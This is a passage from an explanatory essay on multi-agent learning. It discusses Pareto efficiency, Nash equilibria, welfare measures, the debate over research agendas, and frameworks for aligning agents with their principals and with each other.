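Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has both cars there. This outcome is also Pareto efficient by the cars' rewards, so it meets both standards. But both passengers would be better off if the first car took the beachfront. Better training would not help, because each car's route is already its best reply to the other's.

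### People without an agent

No agent represents buyers in the pricing games. The petrol stations earn more when both charge 6, but drivers are better off when both charge 4. If drivers' interests are counted too, neither outcome dominates the other and both are efficient, so Pareto efficiency can't decide between them.

Efficiency generally rules out fewer outcomes as a designer takes more people into account. An outcome that was efficient before the designer counted a new party stays efficient unless some other outcome gives the new party more and everyone already counted exactly the same. Counting the buyers does not affect the equilibria, because buyers have no policy to change in this game.

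### Choosing among efficient outcomes

Suppose two joint policies are efficient. The first gives the two agents rewards of 10 and 2, and the second gives them 6 and 5. Maximising the sum of the rewards selects the first policy, by 12 to 11. Maximising the product selects the second, by 30 to 20, and so does maximising the reward of the worse-off agent, by 5 to 2.

Rescaling one agent's rewards can change which outcome has the highest sum, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, and similar changes can affect the other two measures. As Sourbut and colleagues note, two reward functions represent the same preferences if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Unlike the bonuses in strategically equivalent games, such a change leaves the efficient outcomes as they were, along with the equilibria. The table shows which outcome scores highest on each measure:

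| Agent 2's reward | The two outcomes | Sum | Product | Worse-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 2) and (6, 5) | (10, 2) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Tripled | (10, 6) and (6, 15) | (6, 15) | (6, 15) | Tie |
| Plus 10 | (10, 12) and (6, 15) | (10, 12) | (10, 12) | (10, 12) |

A designer who maximizes the sum of the agents' rewards needs an exchange rate between them. Maximizing the product requires no exchange rate, but it does require a zero point for each agent, usually what that agent would get if the two failed to agree. Maximizing the worse-off agent's reward requires both. The designer cannot infer any of this from the agents' choices, because they would make the same choices under every row of the table.

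*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) cites a theorem by John Harsanyi to justify describing Pareto-optimal policies as those that maximise a fixed weighted sum of the agents' rewards. If agent 1 has a weight of 1 and agent 2 a weight of w, the original outcomes (10, 2) and (6, 5) score 10 + 2w and 6 + 5w, so (6, 5) is better when w is above 4/3. Because both outcomes are efficient, some choice of weights would justify each of them, but efficiency doesn't determine which weights the designer should use.

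In this field, "Pareto" can also refer to trade-offs among a single agent's objectives, which is easy to confuse with efficiency across agents. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each have several objectives, such as a traffic-light controller that must balance throughput against fairness between queues. At a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent can change its policy alone and improve one of its objectives without worsening another. If each agent has only one objective, this is a Nash equilibrium, so mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium even though it is inefficient for the pair.

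Lin and colleagues proved that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the games obtained by giving each agent's objectives positive weights and adding them up. The concept can be very permissive. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has two objectives, its own reward and its partner's. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium if both agents put a weight above 0.8 on their own reward, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if both put a weight below 0.6 on it. If both weights are between these values, the two outcomes in which one agent cooperates and the other defects are equilibria. All four outcomes are therefore Pareto-Nash equilibria, and the choice among them depends on weights that someone has to supply.

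### Five research agendas and the replies

The call for clear aims by Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007 with replies from other researchers. The article distinguishes five agendas:

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule compute an equilibrium or another property of a game? | Finding it with reasonable effort |
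| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn alongside other learners? | Matching their behaviour |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | Nobody gains by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents learn to control a shared system? | The value of the joint policy and the resources it takes to learn |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn to do well against a given class of opponents? | That agent's reward |

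Shoham and colleagues concluded that inventing a learning rule and checking whether it converges to an equilibrium "in and of itself is not well motivated". In research on cooperative agents, equilibrium rarely matters because the agents cannot depart from the algorithm. In research on non-cooperative agents, the goal is a high reward, and convergence is at most a means to it.

One of their examples shows how the two can come apart:

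| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In a single round, Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. If the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player learns to choose Left, and the row player earns 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and they earn 3 and 2. Up is never a best reply, but playing it repeatedly teaches the column player to make a choice that benefits both.

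Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that this kind of teaching depends on meeting the same partner again. In a large population with random, anonymous matching, a player has almost no influence on the opponents it will meet later, so playing for the current round is close to optimal. They also questioned another example, a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants. Shoham and colleagues had pointed out that nobody wins such events by randomising equally. Fudenberg and Levine answered that somebody always wins, so a winner's strategy is poor evidence that the field was out of equilibrium. Showing that would require a strategy that did better on average against the whole field.

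Their larger disagreement was about priorities. Fudenberg and Levine wrote that economists mainly want to describe and predict behaviour, including when play will resemble an equilibrium and what happens if it never settles. For that purpose, convergence is a prediction about people, and a rule is worth studying if it plausibly resembles how they learn. Fudenberg and Levine had little interest in the normative agenda because it assumes that the learning rules start out in equilibrium with one another, which is the kind of thing they want to explain. But they agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium" and that analysing the convergence of arbitrary rules was pointless.

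In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) thought the five agendas were still too closely tied to game theory. In simulated robot football, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, sees only part of the field and makes a decision ten times a second. This is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of identifying an equilibrium and little benefit in describing it as one. He thought it more useful to ask which parts of the task, such as when and where to pass, the robots could learn and how they could learn them. Football also has an unusually clear external objective, winning, so the designers did not need a solution concept to define what to aim for.

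*Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning* (Gordon, 2006) proposed two further agendas, modelling and design, for the problems that come before the agents start learning. Deciding what the rewards should represent seems to belong among these problems. For the learning itself, Gordon singled out the search for algorithms that guarantee convergence to Pareto-dominant equilibria against a wide range of opponents.

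### Equilibrium as a constraint

If agents are free to deviate, equilibrium can matter even to a designer who does not value it for its own sake. An owner who can earn more by retraining its agent will probably do so, and the outcome the designer wanted will not last. On this view, the designer should look for the Nash equilibrium that best serves the external objective.

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers AI developers who each release an agent to act for them, and wants two guarantees. First, the outcome should be the best one by a welfare function that reflects total benefit, fairness and other social aims. Second, no developer should be able to gain by releasing a differently designed agent, given what the others have released. An agreement that meets the second condition is "a self-enforcing contract", because each developer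 wants to keep to it as long as it expects the others to.

This gives the normative agenda a purpose despite Fudenberg and Levine's objection. They saw no reason why people's learning rules should start out in equilibrium, but developers choose their algorithms deliberately and could discuss them before release. The relevant deviation is also different, since a trained program with fixed parameters can't deviate but its owner can replace it.

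The constraint can exclude outcomes that are better for everyone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it leaves only mutual defection. It is unnecessary where one company controls every agent, as in a warehouse. It also only prevents an owner from gaining by changing their own agents alone, so two owners may still be able to gain by changing their agents together. In a repeated game, it may leave a huge number of equilibria, so the outcome selected still depends mostly on the external objective.

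### Asking for an efficient equilibrium

Baumann combines the two standards by proposing that learners should converge to a Pareto-optimal equilibrium if a game has at least one. He argues that convergence to any Nash equilibrium is a poor aim for cooperative AI because many equilibria have low welfare. He considers his own aim realistic because it requires only that the agents leave no "easy wins", meaning changes that would benefit both.

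The weakness also limits what the criterion can achieve. The lopsided arrangement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with average rewards of 1.5 and 4, meets the criterion because it is an efficient equilibrium for patient agents. So does an arrangement in which two petrol stations keep the price that maximises their joint profit by threatening to punish price cuts.

Baumann also discusses a stronger criterion, convergence to the equilibrium with the highest welfare. This would rule out the lopsided arrangement, whose total of 5.5 is below the 6 from mutual cooperation. But the agents need to agree on how to measure welfare. In Baumann's example, one side considers the Nash bargaining solution fair and the other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of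 the most it could gain.

Suppose each of two agents could gain up to 10. Agent 1 can gain up to 5 without reducing what agent 2 can gain, but each unit after that reduces it by 2. The product of their gains is largest when agent 1 gains 5 and agent 2 gains 10. If each instead gets the same fraction of its maximum gain, they gain about 6.67 each. Both outcomes are efficient, and both can reasonably be called fair. But if agent 1 insists on 6.67 and agent 2 insists on 10, their demands are incompatible, and both may end up with nothing.

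According to Baumann, this difficulty does not show up in the games researchers usually study because they have a single, obvious cooperative outcome. He adds that any convergence guarantee depends on the opponents, since no algorithm can achieve cooperation with an agent that always defects. He suggests starting with agents that use the same or a similar algorithm, which is reasonable for theory but leaves out many encounters between different companies' products.

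Garrido-Merchán is harsher about Nash equilibrium, calling it a poor learning target in games that are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, even if it were easy to compute. He cites the familiar problems of multiple and inefficient equilibria, and adds that designers usually want something else, such as welfare, fairness or robustness. He writes that the critique by Shoham and colleagues "remains unanswered" and recommends that researchers state their target and measure success against it.

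The recommendation is sound, but "unanswered" is too strong. Fudenberg and Levine defended studying equilibrium as part of prediction, and Clifton's argument gives developers a reason to care about it when rivals can change their agents. Neither reply makes equilibrium the objective. A rising reward curve among agents that trained together does not establish equilibrium, high welfare or robustness. Garrido-Merchán's advice on measurement shows what stating each target involves. He would test for equilibrium by measuring how much the agents could gain by deviating alone, assess welfare by comparing the result with what a central planner could achieve, and test robustness by pairing the agents with partners they had not trained with.

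### Separating control from cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues built the difference between rewards and wishes into the model itself. A delegation game contains a set of joint actions and two lists of functions, one for the agents' rewards and one for the values of their owners, whom the paper calls principals. Only the agents act. Failures of control arise between an agent and its principal, and failures of cooperation between agents. Each can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of ability, so the framework has four measures:

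- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable reward that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents, by working together, rise above the worst equilibrium towards the best outcome.

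To compute individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale both functions to a common form, so that the choice of units does not matter. They then subtract half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. With the version they used in their experiments, the second car in the example above scores 1 and the first about 0.18.

Perfect control of each agent does not guarantee a good outcome for the principals. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is worth 99 to each principal, mutual defection is worth 1 to each, and lone defection is worth 100 to the defector's principal and 0 to the other. Two agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and always find their best replies will both defect, leaving each principal with 1. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss at a game's only equilibrium can be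 arbitrarily close to the full difference between the worst outcome and the ideal one. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical to one another.

Agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both alone and together, maximise the sum of their own rewards. This guarantees the principals a Pareto-optimal outcome, but not necessarily the highest total value. Suppose two outcomes are worth (10, 2) and (6, 5) to the principals, and agent 2's reward function is three times its principal's. The agents' rewards are then (10, 6) and (6, 15), so they choose the second outcome, although the first has a higher total for the principals. The principals are sure to get their highest total only if the agents' rewards are on the same relative scale as the principals' values.

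In simulations with random games of about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, but more with alignment than with capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited data. Measuring capability requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and observers may never see those other outcomes.

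To use the framework, a designer therefore needs the agents' rewards, each principal's values and a common scale for those values. The framework also assumes that every principal has exactly one agent and that welfare is the average of the principals' values. It can show that a car has misjudged its passenger, but it leaves out the losses of a driver whose petrol is priced by two programs, because that driver is not a principal.

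### Developers who choose different equilibria

Clifton points out that two developers who have solved the problem of control and agreed on a welfare function can still fail if they choose different equilibria. Suppose two companies train fleets of cars in a new town with no traffic rules, and both want as few collisions as possible. One fleet learns to drive on the left and the other on the right. Each company's tests show an efficient equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, but the fleets crash when they meet. Testing either fleet alone could not have revealed the problem.

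Agents trained with different partners fail the same way in the symbol-matching game described earlier. Unlike strangers in a game, developers can agree on a convention before they release anything. This should be easy for driving, because neither side of the road is better. Agreeing is harder when each equilibrium favours a different developer, as with the two bargaining solutions.

The other problem Clifton describes is that agents may start with different beliefs about private information. Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 3 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the threat is genuine with probability above 30%. If the first agent expects the target to put that probability at 50%, it may commit itself to the threat. If the target puts it at 20%, the target refuses and the first agent carries out the threat, even though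 both may have reasoned correctly from their own beliefs.

So agreeing on a welfare function does not settle the outcome either. The developers also need to choose the same equilibrium and keep their agents' beliefs compatible. Rival companies may be reluctant to disclose enough about their systems to arrange this, but they could start with a common procedure for the encounters where failure would be most harmful.

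### Adjusting losses towards a stated objective

Kwon and colleagues assume that someone has stated an objective for the whole system, and they change the agents' incentives to serve it. Each agent begins with its own loss, such as its commute time. A method called D3C replaces this with a weighted mixture of all the agents' losses and learns the weights during training. Its developers designed it to minimise the average loss, but Kwon and colleagues substituted other objectives, including low emissions and equal commutes.

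Mixing losses cannot reach every goal. Kwon and colleagues tested a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. Agent 1's loss is x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and agent 2's is x₂² + (x₁ − 1)². Left alone, both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If both chose ½, they would lose only ½ each. Suppose agent 1 keeps a share a of its own loss and passes the rest to agent 2, while agent 2 keeps a share b and passes the rest to agent 1. Setting the slopes of the mixed losses to zero gives the equilibrium

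x₁ = (1 − b) / (1 + a − b) and x₂ = (1 − a) / (1 + b − a).

Both numbers are below ½ when a + b is above 1, and both are above ½ when a + b is below 1. A designer who wants agent 1 to choose 0.2 and agent 2 to choose 0.8 therefore can't reach that target by moving losses between them. Kwon and colleagues proved that every such target becomes reachable if the agents may also ignore part of the losses. When all agents have the same loss, moving losses between them changes nothing, because a mixture of identical losses is the same loss.

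In the road network, training towards an objective generally gave the best result on that objective. The exception was average commute time, which was shorter when agents trained to reduce both commute time and inequality than when they trained to reduce commute time alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term made the solution easier to learn.

They also used Clean Up, a game in which seven agents eat apples that grow only if some of them clean a nearby river. Agents that all received the group's total reward did well, but two or three of them cleaned constantly while the rest ate. Agents trained on the total reward minus a penalty for inequality achieved a similar total with a much more equal division. They also had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners, though the learning curves came from only three training runs.

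Besides the original rewards, the method needs someone to choose the objective and a designer with the power to change what every agent is trying to achieve. Rival owners might undo the change. The designer also has to predict which equilibrium the agents' learning will reach once their incentives change.

Kwon and colleagues chose their own objectives for their experiments and leave open where objectives should come from in practice. They suggest letting people describe goals in ordinary language, or training a model of the objective on human feedback. Either could add information that the agents' rewards lack. But people giving feedback may disagree, as the voters and judges in the earlier studies did, and whoever combines their answers has to decide how much each person's view counts.
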